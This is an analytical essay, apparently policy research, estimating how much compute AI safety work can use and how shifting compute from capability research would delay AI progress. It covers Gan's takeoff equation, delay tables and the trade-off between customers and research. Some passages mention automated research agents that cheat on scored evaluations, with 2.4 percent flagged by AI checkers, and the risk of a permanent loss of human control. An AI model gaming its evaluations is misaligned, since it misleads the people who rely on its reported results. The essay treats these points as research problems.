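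Run-time safeguards are the best argument for Nanos's view. If customers use the service as much as before and monitoring adds 5 percent to the compute needed to serve them, the company in Gan's reference case needs 2.25 more chips for every 100 it has. Automated researchers and long agent evaluations could add to that. But for a company whose compute doubles every six months, an extra 2.25 percent is about six days of growth. Even safeguards that need as much compute as the 2025 classifiers would add less than a month's growth. Efficiency gains can also remove most of the extra demand, as they did for those classifiers, unless companies respond by running many more checks. Some security measures, such as the more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access in OpenAI's plan, need little compute. Nanos is probably right that safety work increases demand for compute, but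 safeguards on this scale would have a small effect on the total.

The opposing view is that safety research can't use much more compute because it is short of people and ideas. Wen and colleagues write that "we have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them", which supports a shortage of people but not of ideas. Chen and colleagues also think that a shortage of researchers' time limits progress on common alignment failures, because a person has to propose a method, run the experiment and check that the fix holds up elsewhere. At Google DeepMind, the choice of tools seems to have mattered too. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the interpretability team had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders, even as the team released its largest set of such tools.

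If a company's 300 safety researchers shared the equivalent of 36,000 H100s, each would have 120 chips running day and night. At that rate, the 1,000 chip-hours for the transcoder paper would take a little over eight hours. Researchers doing work of that size would struggle to use twice as many chips. Those who need to train or repeatedly test the company's largest models might still have to wait for chips, since a single experiment could occupy hundreds or thousands of them.

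Automated researchers would ease the shortage of people but shift some of the difficulty to evaluating their work. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to become designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting their flaws. Agents also produce more than people can check. Chen and colleagues' agents produced about 150 scored methods per failure in at most 240 hours of agent time. At that rate, 3,500 agents would produce more than 50,000 methods a day. Chen and colleagues used other AI systems to check for cheating, which also takes compute, and flagged 2.4 percent of the methods.

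Automatic scoring works for failures with good tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research also includes important tasks with no clear measure of success, where neither people nor AI systems can reliably spot mistakes. A company could use a lot of compute on such research and become wrongly confident that its next model was safe. Using more compute to run additional AI agents would not fix this if they made the same mistakes.

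The evidence therefore suggests that how much compute safety work can use depends on the type of work. A company that doubled its safety compute could use it for monitoring, for experiments on its largest models and for automated work on failures it can measure. It would get less from giving more chips to people who already have enough, or to agents whose results nobody can judge. The AI Futures Project's proposal for a legal minimum partly accounts for this uncertainty. The minimum would start at about 5 percent of compute and rise to a level such as 25 percent only once the work seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress. For a company of Anthropic's size at the end of 2025, 25 percent would be equivalent to about 300,000 H100s.

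## How far does capability progress slow when research loses compute?

When a company moves compute out of capability research, its capability progress probably slows by a smaller percentage than the compute falls. Most of the cuts under discussion would delay new capabilities by months rather than years. These estimates come from models in which several of the most important numbers are assumptions. In this section, growth means the pace of capability gains.

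### Gan's equation

The simplest of these models is Gan's, which also appears in two companion papers, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). It covers a future "takeoff" in which AI does more and more of the research. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone that the AI Futures Project calls Automated Coder. At 1, AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In between,

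pace = φ(*F*) × (*x* × *K*)<sup>ε</sup>.

*K* is the company's installed compute and *x* is the share that goes to capability research, so *x* × *K* is the compute that capability researchers can use. Gan sets *K* to 1 at the start and lets it double every six months. φ(*F*) is research productivity, the pace that a given amount of compute produces when researchers work with a model of capability *F*. Gan assumes φ(*F*) rises tenfold during the takeoff, because stronger models help more with research. The exponent ε is the research elasticity, the percentage change in pace when research compute changes by one percent. Gan assumes it is one half.

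At full speed, capability research gets half of the compute and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Installed compute grows eightfold in that time, which multiplies the pace of progress by √8, or about 2.8. Better research models multiply it by another 10, so progress is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

If the company cuts its research share from 50 to 40 percent, researchers lose a fifth of their compute. The pace at a given capability and date falls to

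(40/50)<sup>0.5</sup> = 0.89

of what it would have been, a loss of 11 percent. With an elasticity of 0.25 it would fall to 0.95, and with an elasticity of 0.75 to 0.85. Only an elasticity of 1 would make progress fall by the full fifth.

An elasticity below 1 makes sense if some experiments are more useful than others, because a company with fewer chips can drop the least promising ones first. It also keeps its staff, its methods and what it learned from earlier work.

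### From a slower pace to a later date

To work out the delay, Gan turns the equation into a "research clock" by dividing both sides by φ(*F*). The right side is then (*x* × *K*)<sup>ε</sup>, which Gan calls research capacity, and the left side depends only on how far capability has risen. So a company reaches a given capability once it has accumulated a fixed amount of research capacity, however long that takes.

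With compute doubling every six months and an elasticity of one half, research capacity doubles every twelve months. The capacity that a full-speed company has accumulated by month *t* is then proportional to 2<sup>*t*/12</sup> − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18. A company with a smaller research share accumulates capacity more slowly, by a factor of *m* = (*x*/50%)<sup>0.5</sup>. It finishes in the month *T* when

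*m* × (2<sup>*T*/12</sup> − 1) = 1.83.

If the company halves its research share to 25 percent, *m* is 0.707. Then 2<sup>*T*/12</sup> is 1 + 1.83/0.707, or 3.59, which makes *T* 22.1 months. Halving research compute therefore delays the end of the takeoff by 4.1 months. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Research share | Pace at the start, relative to full speed | Month of completion | Delay in months | Delay if compute did not grow |
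|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 18.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.89 | 19.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 22.1 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| 15% | 0.55 | 25.4 | 7.4 | 14.9 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 28.2 | 10.2 | 22.2 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 33.1 | 15.1 | 38.9 |

All of these are scenarios. The 18 months come from an example that the AI Futures Project based on rough judgements to illustrate its proposals. Gan chose the elasticity, the tenfold rise in productivity and the 50 percent share. Gan also takes installed compute as given, so the company has the same chips on the same dates whatever its research share. The delays assume that the compute comes from capability research, not from serving customers.

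The clock also gives an estimate of how much the safety targets would delay capability progress. Over an 18-month takeoff, doubling the share of research compute that Anthropic reported using for safety in July 2026, at the expense of capability research, would cause a delay of about 11 days. Raising that share to a third would cause a delay of about two months.

With research compute at 15 percent, progress starts at 55 percent of the full-speed pace. But compute and models keep improving, so in less than eight months the company is advancing faster than a full-speed company did on the first day of the takeoff.

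### Why growing compute shortens the delay

If compute did not grow, a company with half the research compute would take √2 times as long to reach each capability. An 18-month takeoff would take 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months, compared with 4.1 months if compute did grow.

Growth in installed compute makes up for part of the cut because the slowed company does its later work with more chips. The full-speed company finishes in month 18, when research has 4 of the 8 units of installed compute. The company that halved its research share finishes in month 22.1, when research has 3.2 of about 12.9 units. It started with half as much research compute as the full-speed company, but finishes with 80 percent of what that company had in month 18.

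Compute growth also limits how long the delay can be. If compute doubles every six months, a company that halves its research share has as much research compute as it would otherwise have had six months earlier, so it can't fall more than six months behind the full-speed path, whatever the elasticity. For a cut from 50 to 15 percent, the limit is 10.4 months, the time compute takes to grow by a factor of 50/15. Gan applies the same reasoning in reverse to show that a company that starts the takeoff a year late can follow the full-speed path exactly, a year behind, with only an eighth of its compute in capability research, because its total compute has quadrupled in the meantime.

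Capability progress therefore slows a lot only when research gets a very small share of compute. Gan calculates that three competing companies would want to stretch the takeoff to 69 months if they could agree on a common research share. Putting 69 months into the research clock gives a share of about 0.06 percent. By the end, installed compute would be nearly 3,000 times its starting level, so that share would provide about three and a half times as much research compute as each company had at full speed in month 0. The example shows that a fixed percentage limits research less each month that compute grows, though it is not a forecast that compute will grow this much in nearly six years.

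A temporary halt has the same weakness. Suppose a company stops capability research for the first year of the takeoff and then goes back to a 50 percent share. By then it has four times as much compute, and research capacity accumulates twice as fast as it did at the start. On the research clock, completion comes at month 23.2, only about five months later than without the halt. This assumes that the company doesn't use the year to prepare for the restart, which could shorten the delay. The AI Futures Project also points out that a rule sending all compute to customers would not stop people from finding ways to run models more efficiently.

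Compute that builds up during a halt is one kind of overhang. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research organisation Forethought examines an extreme case, in which a US-China deal pauses software progress from around 2030 while both countries keep adding chips. Total compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033. Forethought warns that if the deal broke down then, an intelligence explosion would run about 25 times as fast, so one that would have lasted a year could take two weeks. With Gan's elasticity, 100 times the compute would make research only 10 times as fast, and the year would shrink to about five weeks. In either case, using the accumulated compute for research would undo much of the delay from the pause.

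### Most of the delay comes early

In Gan's model, cutting research's share of compute slows progress most at the start. A company that halves the usual share begins at 0.71 times the pace of one that keeps it. When the slower company reaches the top of the capability scale, its pace is 0.90 times what the other company's was at the same capability, because it gets there later and has more chips by then.

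The acceleration in φ(*F*) makes the imbalance larger. At full speed, capability takes 15.1 months to reach the halfway point and 2.9 months to cover the other half. Halving the research share delays the halfway point to month 18.8 and lengthens the second half to 3.3 months, so 3.7 of the 4.1 months of delay come before the halfway point. Even a cut to 15 percent lengthens the second half by only about 0.6 months.

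The AI Futures Project considers this a serious drawback of its own proposal for fixed shares. It argues that the extra time would be more useful late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and stronger models could help with alignment. Lowering the limit on the research share over time would move more of the delay to the end, but companies would have to keep giving up research compute just as it became most productive.

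Another way to slow the later stages is to reduce φ(*F*) instead of *x*. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In its modelling, this rule would allow faster progress than minimum compute shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. Gan models the rule by replacing φ(*F*) with the productivity of the older model. A one-year delay then requires a lag of 21 months. To get the same delay through compute alone, a company would have to hold its research share at 7.7 percent.

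elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, conclude that compute caps are about as good as such lags or slightly better. They were replying to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate compute. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag does more in the long run. Their comparison fits Gan's equation, in which a cut in *x* takes effect at once, while a lag matters most when each new model is much better at research than the last.

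### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project has modelled two proposals of its own. The August 2026 version reserves at least 70 percent of compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. But the project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so capability research effectively has 10 percent. The project starts the rule at Automated Coder, the same point from which Gan measures time.

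By Gan's clock, an effective share of 10 percent would cause a delay of about 10 months if the company would otherwise have given capability research 50 percent. Without spillover from safety research, the share would be 5 percent and the delay about 15 months, so the spillover assumption shortens the delay by five months. Each percentage point matters more when capability research has very little compute. Gan calculates that one point changes the date by 0.11 months near a share of 50 percent. The same formula gives 0.7 months near 10 percent.

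The project ran the August case in its own AI Futures Model, which seems to respond more strongly to compute than Gan's model does. According to Forethought, the project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which implies an elasticity of about 0.7 (10<sup>0.7</sup> is roughly 5). If Gan's scenario used that elasticity and was otherwise unchanged, an effective share of 10 percent would set progress back by nearly 12 months instead of 10.

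A higher elasticity is reasonable if the cut falls on everything that capability research uses, because Gan's single exponent then has to cover three effects. With fewer chips, a company runs fewer experiments, so it finds better training methods more slowly. It also has less compute for training, which limits what it can do with the methods it finds. If AI agents do the research, the company can also run fewer of them.

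The November estimate, from Larsen and Dean, was a one-year delay from a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of their proposal, which they published quickly because they considered the situation urgent. Gan's scenario gives 7.4 months for the same share. Much of the gap could come from the inputs. The next table starts from Gan's scenario and changes one assumption after another, keeping the earlier changes:

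| Assumption changed | Delay from a 15 percent cap |
|---|---|
| None (Gan's scenario) | 7.4 months |
| Research starts with 64 percent of compute, not 50 | 9.1 months |
| Elasticity is 0.7, not 0.5 | 10.6 months |
| The milestone is 36 months away at full speed, not 18 | 12.1 months |

The 64 percent share comes from Larsen and Dean's example accounts. The last change matters because their cap would begin on a fixed date, possibly well before Automated Coder, which members of the AI Futures Project expect between 2027 and 2030. The longer a company is under the cap, the further it falls behind, up to a limit set by compute growth. For a cut from 64 to 15 percent, that limit is 12.6 months.

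This shows that someone who accepted Gan's equation could reach about the same number as Larsen and Dean with different but defensible inputs, so the two estimates are weaker evidence of disagreement than they look. It doesn't show how Larsen and Dean got their year. Both estimates also assume that compute keeps growing, the assumption that most affects the size of the delay.

The definition of capability research also differs. Larsen and Dean count any compute that improves capabilities as capability research, including projects that also improve safety, as well as data generation and internal use of models for capability work. Gan assumes, in the simplest version of the model, that safety research doesn't advance capabilities. A 15 percent cap would be stricter under Larsen and Dean's definition, because some of what Gan calls safety research would count toward the cap.

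### How much does the elasticity matter?

The elasticity is the number in Gan's equation with the least evidence behind it, so it is worth seeing what happens when it changes. The table keeps the full-speed takeoff at 18 months and compute doubling every six months:

| Elasticity | Delay at a 40% share | Delay at 25% | Delay at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 months | 2.6 months | 4.6 months |
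| 0.50 | 1.3 months | 4.1 months | 7.4 months |
| 0.75 | 1.6 months | 5.0 months | 8.9 months |
| 1.00 | 1.7 months | 5.4 months | 9.6 months |

The delays are much shorter if the true elasticity is well below one half, but only a little longer if it is above one half, because compute growth limits them. Even if progress fell in full proportion to research compute, halving the research share would cause a delay of 5.4 months. The scenario can therefore overstate the delay by much more than it can understate it, unless compute grows more slowly than Gan assumes or the equation has the wrong form.

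### Does compute limit research?

Estimating the elasticity from history is difficult because companies have added compute, hired staff and improved their research tools at the same time. If progress speeds up, any of the three could be the reason.

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines this trend with a theoretical model of how compute and algorithms lengthen time horizons, and derives that the two growth rates must be proportional. Under this result, if compute starts growing half as fast, time horizons do too.

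To test the theory, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute on logarithmic scales, and the slope was about the same in both families, even though their developers had used different algorithms. The theory also implied that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result by about 3.5 times each year, which agrees with an earlier estimate by other researchers.

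The experiment supports the idea that training compute matters, but it provides little evidence about the elasticity. Comparing a small and a large Llama model shows what happens when a developer applies the same methods with more compute, but not how many better methods the developer would have found with more chips for experiments. The researchers describe this evidence as limited.

The paper forecasts a much larger slowdown from lost compute than Gan's table does. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, it estimates that AI would reach one-month time horizons at 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests. One reason for the difference is that the paper studies a lasting fall in the growth rate of compute, whereas a company that cuts its research share loses a fixed fraction once. After a one-off cut, research compute starts from a lower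 level but doubles as often as before, while a lower growth rate leaves compute further below the original trend every year.

The other reason is that the two models link compute to progress differently. In Gan's equation, the pace depends on how much compute researchers have, so a company whose compute stopped growing at the start of the takeoff would still finish it, but in about 32 months instead of 18. In the 2025 paper, progress depends on how fast compute grows, so time horizons would stop getting longer if compute stopped growing. If compute took twelve months to double instead of six, the takeoff would last about 22.5 months under Gan's equation, but 36 if progress were strictly proportional to compute growth. The 2025 paper uses data from years in which compute grew steadily, so it isn't direct evidence of what happens when that growth slows. If progress does depend on ever more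 compute, slower compute growth would delay it more than Gan's equation implies.

ChinaTalk gives a separate reason why a company may lose less capability than its loss of compute suggests. Each step up in capability multiplies the compute needed. If every step took ten times as much compute as the last, a company that gave up half of its compute would lose about 0.3 of a step. This is compatible with the straight lines in the 2025 paper, where equal percentage changes in compute lead to equal percentage changes in time horizon.

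Chinese developers are an imperfect test of how far a company can get with fewer chips, because they follow closely enough to copy methods that others have already discovered. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Their current lag therefore understates how much a shortage of compute would hold back a company at the frontier.

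### When the elasticity might change

Gan uses the same elasticity for small and large cuts, and from the beginning of the takeoff to the end. Both simplifications may fail.

Large cuts may make some research impractical, not just slower. Suppose a training run would normally take 30 percent of a company's compute for three months. Under a 15 percent cap, the run would take six months if the company's total compute stayed the same, and it would leave no chips for experiments. Researchers could test ideas on smaller models, but the results don't always carry over to large ones, as Wen and colleagues' trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests. If many important results appear only at large scale, a 90 percent cut could slow progress more than an elasticity measured on small changes would predict.

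The elasticity could also rise as AI takes over research, so an estimate from today's companies could be too low to apply during a takeoff. As an illustration, suppose the pace of progress scales with experiment compute to the power 0.4 and research labour to the power 0.3. While people supply the labour, halving research compute doesn't change the amount of labour, and the pace falls to 0.5<sup>0.4</sup>, or 0.76 of its original level. Once AI agents supply the labour, halving research compute also halves the number of agents, and the pace falls to 0.5<sup>0.7</sup>, or 0.62.

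A company might reduce the slowdown by changing how it uses its remaining compute. It could run fewer agents and keep more chips for experiments, or have its agents plan each experiment more carefully. These changes would work well, and the shortage of chips would slow progress relatively little, if careful analysis can rule out most bad ideas without testing them. If researchers have to run an experiment to learn whether an idea works, the shortage limits progress however many ideas they have.

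### If compute grows more slowly

The delays also depend on how fast installed compute grows for reasons unrelated to the shift. Gan describes a doubling every six months as a fast case. Anthropic's compute spending grew at that rate between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's chips for 2024 and 2025 imply about the same rate.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave an earlier, lower estimate of about 2.2 times a year for the growth of OpenAI's compute stock, apparently counted in dollars rather than chips. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every ten or eleven months. At that rate, with the takeoff in Gan's scenario still lasting 18 months at full speed, the delay from halving research would rise from 4.1 months to about 5.2, and the delay from cutting it to 15 percent would rise from 7.4 months to about 9.5.

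Epoch AI also expects growth to slow as projects get larger, because its best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. Longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030, on the trend at the time, to about 2035. A company that cut its research share would then wait longer for new chips to make up for the ones it had moved.

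## Does it matter whether customers or capability research give up the compute?

Which kind of growth falls depends on where the compute comes from. Taking it from customers reduces the services they receive, while taking it from capability research slows capability gains. A company can instead buy more chips for safety research, which raises installed compute and spending.

### Three ways to find ten units

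Suppose a company with 100 units of compute, split as in Gan's reference case, wants ten more units for safety research. The table below uses Gan's research elasticity of one half and his assumption that the value of services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, so each extra unit is worth less to customers than the one before.

| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research | Bought in addition |
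|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Customer inference | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| Capability research | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Installed compute | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Spending on compute | Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 10% or more |
| Services delivered | Worth about 12% less | Unchanged at first, but better models arrive later | Unchanged |
| Pace of capability gains | Unchanged | About 11% slower at first | Unchanged |

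Customers lose something in both of the first two cases. When they give up the ten units, they lose 22 percent of their compute and about 12 percent of its value. When the units come from capability research, customers keep their compute, but an 18-month takeoff ends about 1.3 months later and they wait longer for better models.

The ten units may be hard to buy quickly, even though a company whose compute doubles every six months adds that much in less than a month. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit for short-term compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At its average price, a tenth more compute in the second quarter of 2026 would have cost the company about $556 million, more than half of the nearly $1 billion operating profit that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on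 what it costs* reports for the quarter.

The chips are also additional only if the company would not otherwise have bought them for something else. If it would have bought them for capability research, then capability research loses them. Chips bought with public or philanthropic money are more likely to be additional. Even then, the world's installed compute rises only if chipmakers produce more chips, and another buyer doesn't get fewer as a result.

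### What each source buys and costs

Gan compares only the first two sources. In the model, a regulator tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe (a permanent loss of human control over AI) during the takeoff. The regulator may not delay any capability by more than 12 months or reduce services to customers by more than a fixed amount.

In the main case, that amount is 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received during the takeoff. If all the redirected compute comes from customers, the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and the customer share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. The modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent, and no capability is delayed.

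With Gan's numbers, taking the next percentage point of compute for safety from capability research reduces risk 25 percent more than taking it from customers. Losing compute slows capability research, which affects risk in two ways. It lowers risk by giving safety knowledge more months to build up before each stronger model arrives. But it also means the company runs each model for longer, which creates more chances for that model to cause harm. The first effect is larger with Gan's numbers.

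How much customers lose depends on what Gan calls the value of finishing, which is how much they gain if the takeoff ends a month earlier. At the end of the takeoff, the company no longer needs compute for capability research. If customers can use all of that compute, their share jumps to 95 percent. If they can use none of it, perhaps because the data centres suit training better than serving, their share only returns to 45 percent. Delay harms customers much more in the first case because they wait longer for a large increase in service.

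The next table shows the result for one percentage point. Gan measures services on an index, and customers would receive 31.3 units over a full-speed takeoff. Risk is the cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. A 75 percent chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

| | From customers | From research, if customers can use all the freed compute | From research, if they can use none |
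|---|---|---|---|
| Services lost | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Hazard removed | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Hazard removed per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Since a point from research removes 25 percent more hazard, it is worth up to 25 percent more in lost services, or about 0.49 units. The actual loss reaches 0.49 when finishing would raise the value of customers' services by 34 percent. Under the square-root assumption, their share of compute then has to rise from 35.2 percent to

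35.2% × 1.343² ≈ 63.5%.

If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff, taking the next percentage point from them reduces growth less than taking it from capability research. The reverse is true if they could use less than that.

The more compute that customers could use later, the stronger the case for taking some from them now, because slowing capability research instead would delay a bigger improvement for them.

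The loss of services also need not last for the whole takeoff. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less early on because they have less compute and weaker models. Among Gan's plans that change the shares only once, the best one gives safety 25.8 percent of compute until capability reaches 0.3 on the model's scale, about 12 months in, and then returns to the reference split. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 52 percent for the same total loss of services, again without delaying any capability.

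### How easily the answer changes

The 63.5 percent threshold applies to one set of assumptions and one size of transfer. The more compute customers give up, the larger the loss from each further percentage point. Gan finds that once customers are down to 22 percent of compute and safety has 28 percent, taking compute from capability research does less harm, even if customers could use all the freed compute later. The 25 percent safety share that the AI Futures Project proposes is slightly below that point. The project would take the compute from capability research anyway, because it wants to slow capability gains as well as fund safety.

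The answer also depends on the research elasticity. Below 0.31, taking compute from research causes so little delay that the compute should come from research, regardless of how much customers could use later. Above 0.85, it should come from customers, even if they could use none of the freed compute.

The answer depends at least as much on how quickly extra services lose their value. Gan replaces the square root, an exponent of 0.5, with other exponents. At 0.75, the threshold drops to 42.9 percent, and customers should give up the compute in either case. At 0.25, it rises to 239.9 percent, above any possible customer share, so research should always give up the compute. Gan concedes that the exponent is a choice about how to value services, not an estimate. Short-run studies of demand for language models suggest a low exponent, which favours taking compute from research, but customers may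 respond differently over longer periods.

The starting split of compute can also change the answer. If capability research begins with more than 64 percent of compute, it should give up the compute for safety regardless of how much customers could use later. This threshold applies to research's share today, and it is only by coincidence close to the 63.5 percent threshold for customers' later share. Since at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, Gan concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research.

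That conclusion is uncertain because not all of the 73 percent is capability research. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users took at most $640 million of the $8.95 billion total. Subtracting that from the 73 percent leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent of the total, for training, research and internal use. If 6 percent of that amount went to safety work, as in the July week, the rest would be about 62 percent of the total, slightly below Gan's limit. Some internal use probably isn't research either. But the 66 percent is a minimum, so capability research could still be above the limit.

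A simpler reason to take the compute from research at Anthropic is that the cut would be proportionally smaller. Ten percent of Anthropic's compute spending would be about 38 percent of what it spends on serving paying customers, who are already short of compute, but at most 15 percent of what it spends on training, research and internal use. Gan infers that Anthropic values an extra unit of research compute more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would value that research less than Anthropic does.

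Gan's model contains no prices, so it leaves out the effect on revenue. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers, so it earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent serving them. It could turn away the least profitable requests first, so a small cut would probably lose less revenue per dollar than that average. Even so, taking compute from customers could reduce the money available for new chips sooner than taking it from research would.

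The model's other weaknesses are that it assumes a single regulator sets the split for one company, which obeys, and that it represents competition only through the 12-month limit on delays. In Gan's companion paper on three racing companies, raising every company's safety share to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while a common limit on research, set in the companies' joint interest, lowers it to 4.1 percent. Taking safety compute from customers lets the race continue, so it may achieve much less than a rule that slows every company.

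The risk figures and the 18-month takeoff both come from the AI Futures Project's example. Starting from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent doesn't change the threshold. The result depends more on how productive safety research is. If it is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research no longer removes more hazard than taking compute from customers. The paper is also a preprint, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code. The comparison helps show what the choice depends on, but the 63.5 percent figure shouldn't guide policy by itself.

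### What happens when compute gets cheaper

Governments could fund safety compute by subsidizing chips for AI developers, but the developers might use the extra chips for something else. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this problem as a race. Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. A developer with better performance is more likely to win a prize, but if any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone is harmed.

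Performance *p* and safety *s* depend on the compute used for each, *X*<sub>p</sub> and *X*<sub>s</sub>:

*p* = *B* × *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

*s* = *A* × *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × *p*<sup>−θ</sup>

Safety, *s*, is the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 percent chance that it doesn't. *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents α and β determine how much compute helps safety and performance, and θ determines how much harder a system gets to make safe as its performance improves.

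If a developer multiplies both amounts of compute by *c*, its safety changes by a factor of *c*<sup>α − θβ</sup>. More compute therefore makes it safer only if θ is below α/β. The developers might also split their compute differently when the price falls, so Jensen and colleagues solved for the split each would choose in response to the other. They found that, for identical developers, cheaper compute still raises safety when θ is below α/β and lowers it when θ is above.

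To see the size of the effect, suppose that two developers each start with a 90 percent chance of not causing a disaster. Compute becomes cheaper, and both buy four times as much while keeping the same split. With α and β both at 0.5, performance doubles:

| θ | Safety odds for each developer | Chance that one causes no disaster | Chance that neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price fell | 9 | 90% | 81% |
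| 0.5 | 12.7 | 92.7% | 86% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 81.8% | 67% |

When θ is 2, each developer needs 16 times as much safety compute to keep its odds at 9. A developer that began with 50 units for performance and 5 for safety would need 200 for performance and 80 for safety. Safety's share of the total would have to rise from 9 to 29 percent just to keep the system from becoming more dangerous.

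Total compute and performance grow by the same amount in all three cases, so neither shows whether safety is improving. A tax that made compute more expensive would slow the growth of both, but in this example it would raise safety only if θ were above 1. Nobody knows the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues note that far less research exists on how safety responds to compute than on how performance does.

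Gan's baseline is closer to the case where cheaper compute is dangerous. It assumes that the speed of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. If a company doubles all its compute without changing the split, capability research speeds up but safety learning does not. Extra chips would still help if the company used them only for safety, because the safety share would rise.

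A subsidy for one developer has less predictable effects. In the race model, a small subsidy can lower safety by intensifying competition, but a very large one puts the developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. The second result assumes a fixed prize. If better performance is valuable in itself, the leader still has a reason to neglect safety. Jensen and colleagues also tested their claims at selected values rather than proving them, and their model covers a single round of decisions with compute as the only input.

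In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen argues that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than just changing the price. Even a grant of chips reserved for safety can increase the compute used for capability research. Suppose a funder gives a company ten units for safety research, and the company moves the five units it already used for safety into capability research. The company can truthfully report that it uses every donated chip for safety, but safety has gained only five units and capability research has gained the other five. To prevent this, the funder would have to require the company to keep using its own five units for safety, or give the chips to researchers elsewhere.

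## How much does safety research advance capabilities?

Some safety research also makes models more capable, so when a company moves compute from capability research to safety, capability gains slow by less than the size of the move suggests. Nobody has measured how much less. The AI Futures Project assumes that compute used for safety advances capabilities about a fifth as much as the same compute used for capability research, and Gan tests the same fraction. If that fraction is right, moving ten percentage points of compute to safety slows capability gains as much as simply removing eight points from capability research would. Growth in this section mostly means the pace of capability gains, though some spillovers affect services and spending first.

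### How safety work makes AI more capable

"Capability" can mean what a model is able to do, or how well people can get it to do what they want. Alignment research aims directly at the second, so it almost always increases capability in that sense. For example, if a model could fix a bug but ignores the request, training it to follow instructions makes it useful to a programmer even if it learns nothing new about code.

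Safety research can also make models more capable. Interpretability researchers who find out why a model makes a certain mistake may be able to fix the training that caused it. Wen and colleagues ran their weak-to-strong experiments to prepare for a time when people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, but a method that works would also help developers get better results from a strong model in any field where expert answers are scarce.

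Evaluations can be reused as training material. To find out whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack or do AI research, a safety team has to build realistic tasks and a way to score them automatically. A capability team needs the same things for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Evaluations can also give outsiders ideas. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, the group that later became METR tested how well the model could act as an agent. Some people in the field suspected that the published account of these tests inspired AutoGPT, an early program that let GPT-4 work through long tasks by itself. Other developers were already building similar tools, so any speedup was probably a matter of weeks.

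Reliability affects services and revenue before it affects capability. A business that doesn't trust current agents with its files may buy one that rarely deletes them, and the developer can spend the revenue on chips. Finishing safety measures sooner can also bring a release forward. According to Gan, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace.

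Some safety work reduces capabilities. The AI Futures Project wants companies to have a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs, such as models that avoid long reasoning people can't read. A company that adopted such a design would get less capability from the same compute. An average spillover of one fifth could therefore include projects that advance capabilities a lot, many that have no effect on them and a few that reduce them.

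### The case of human feedback

The standard example of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it as alignment research, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define in a formula. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* so that

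P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

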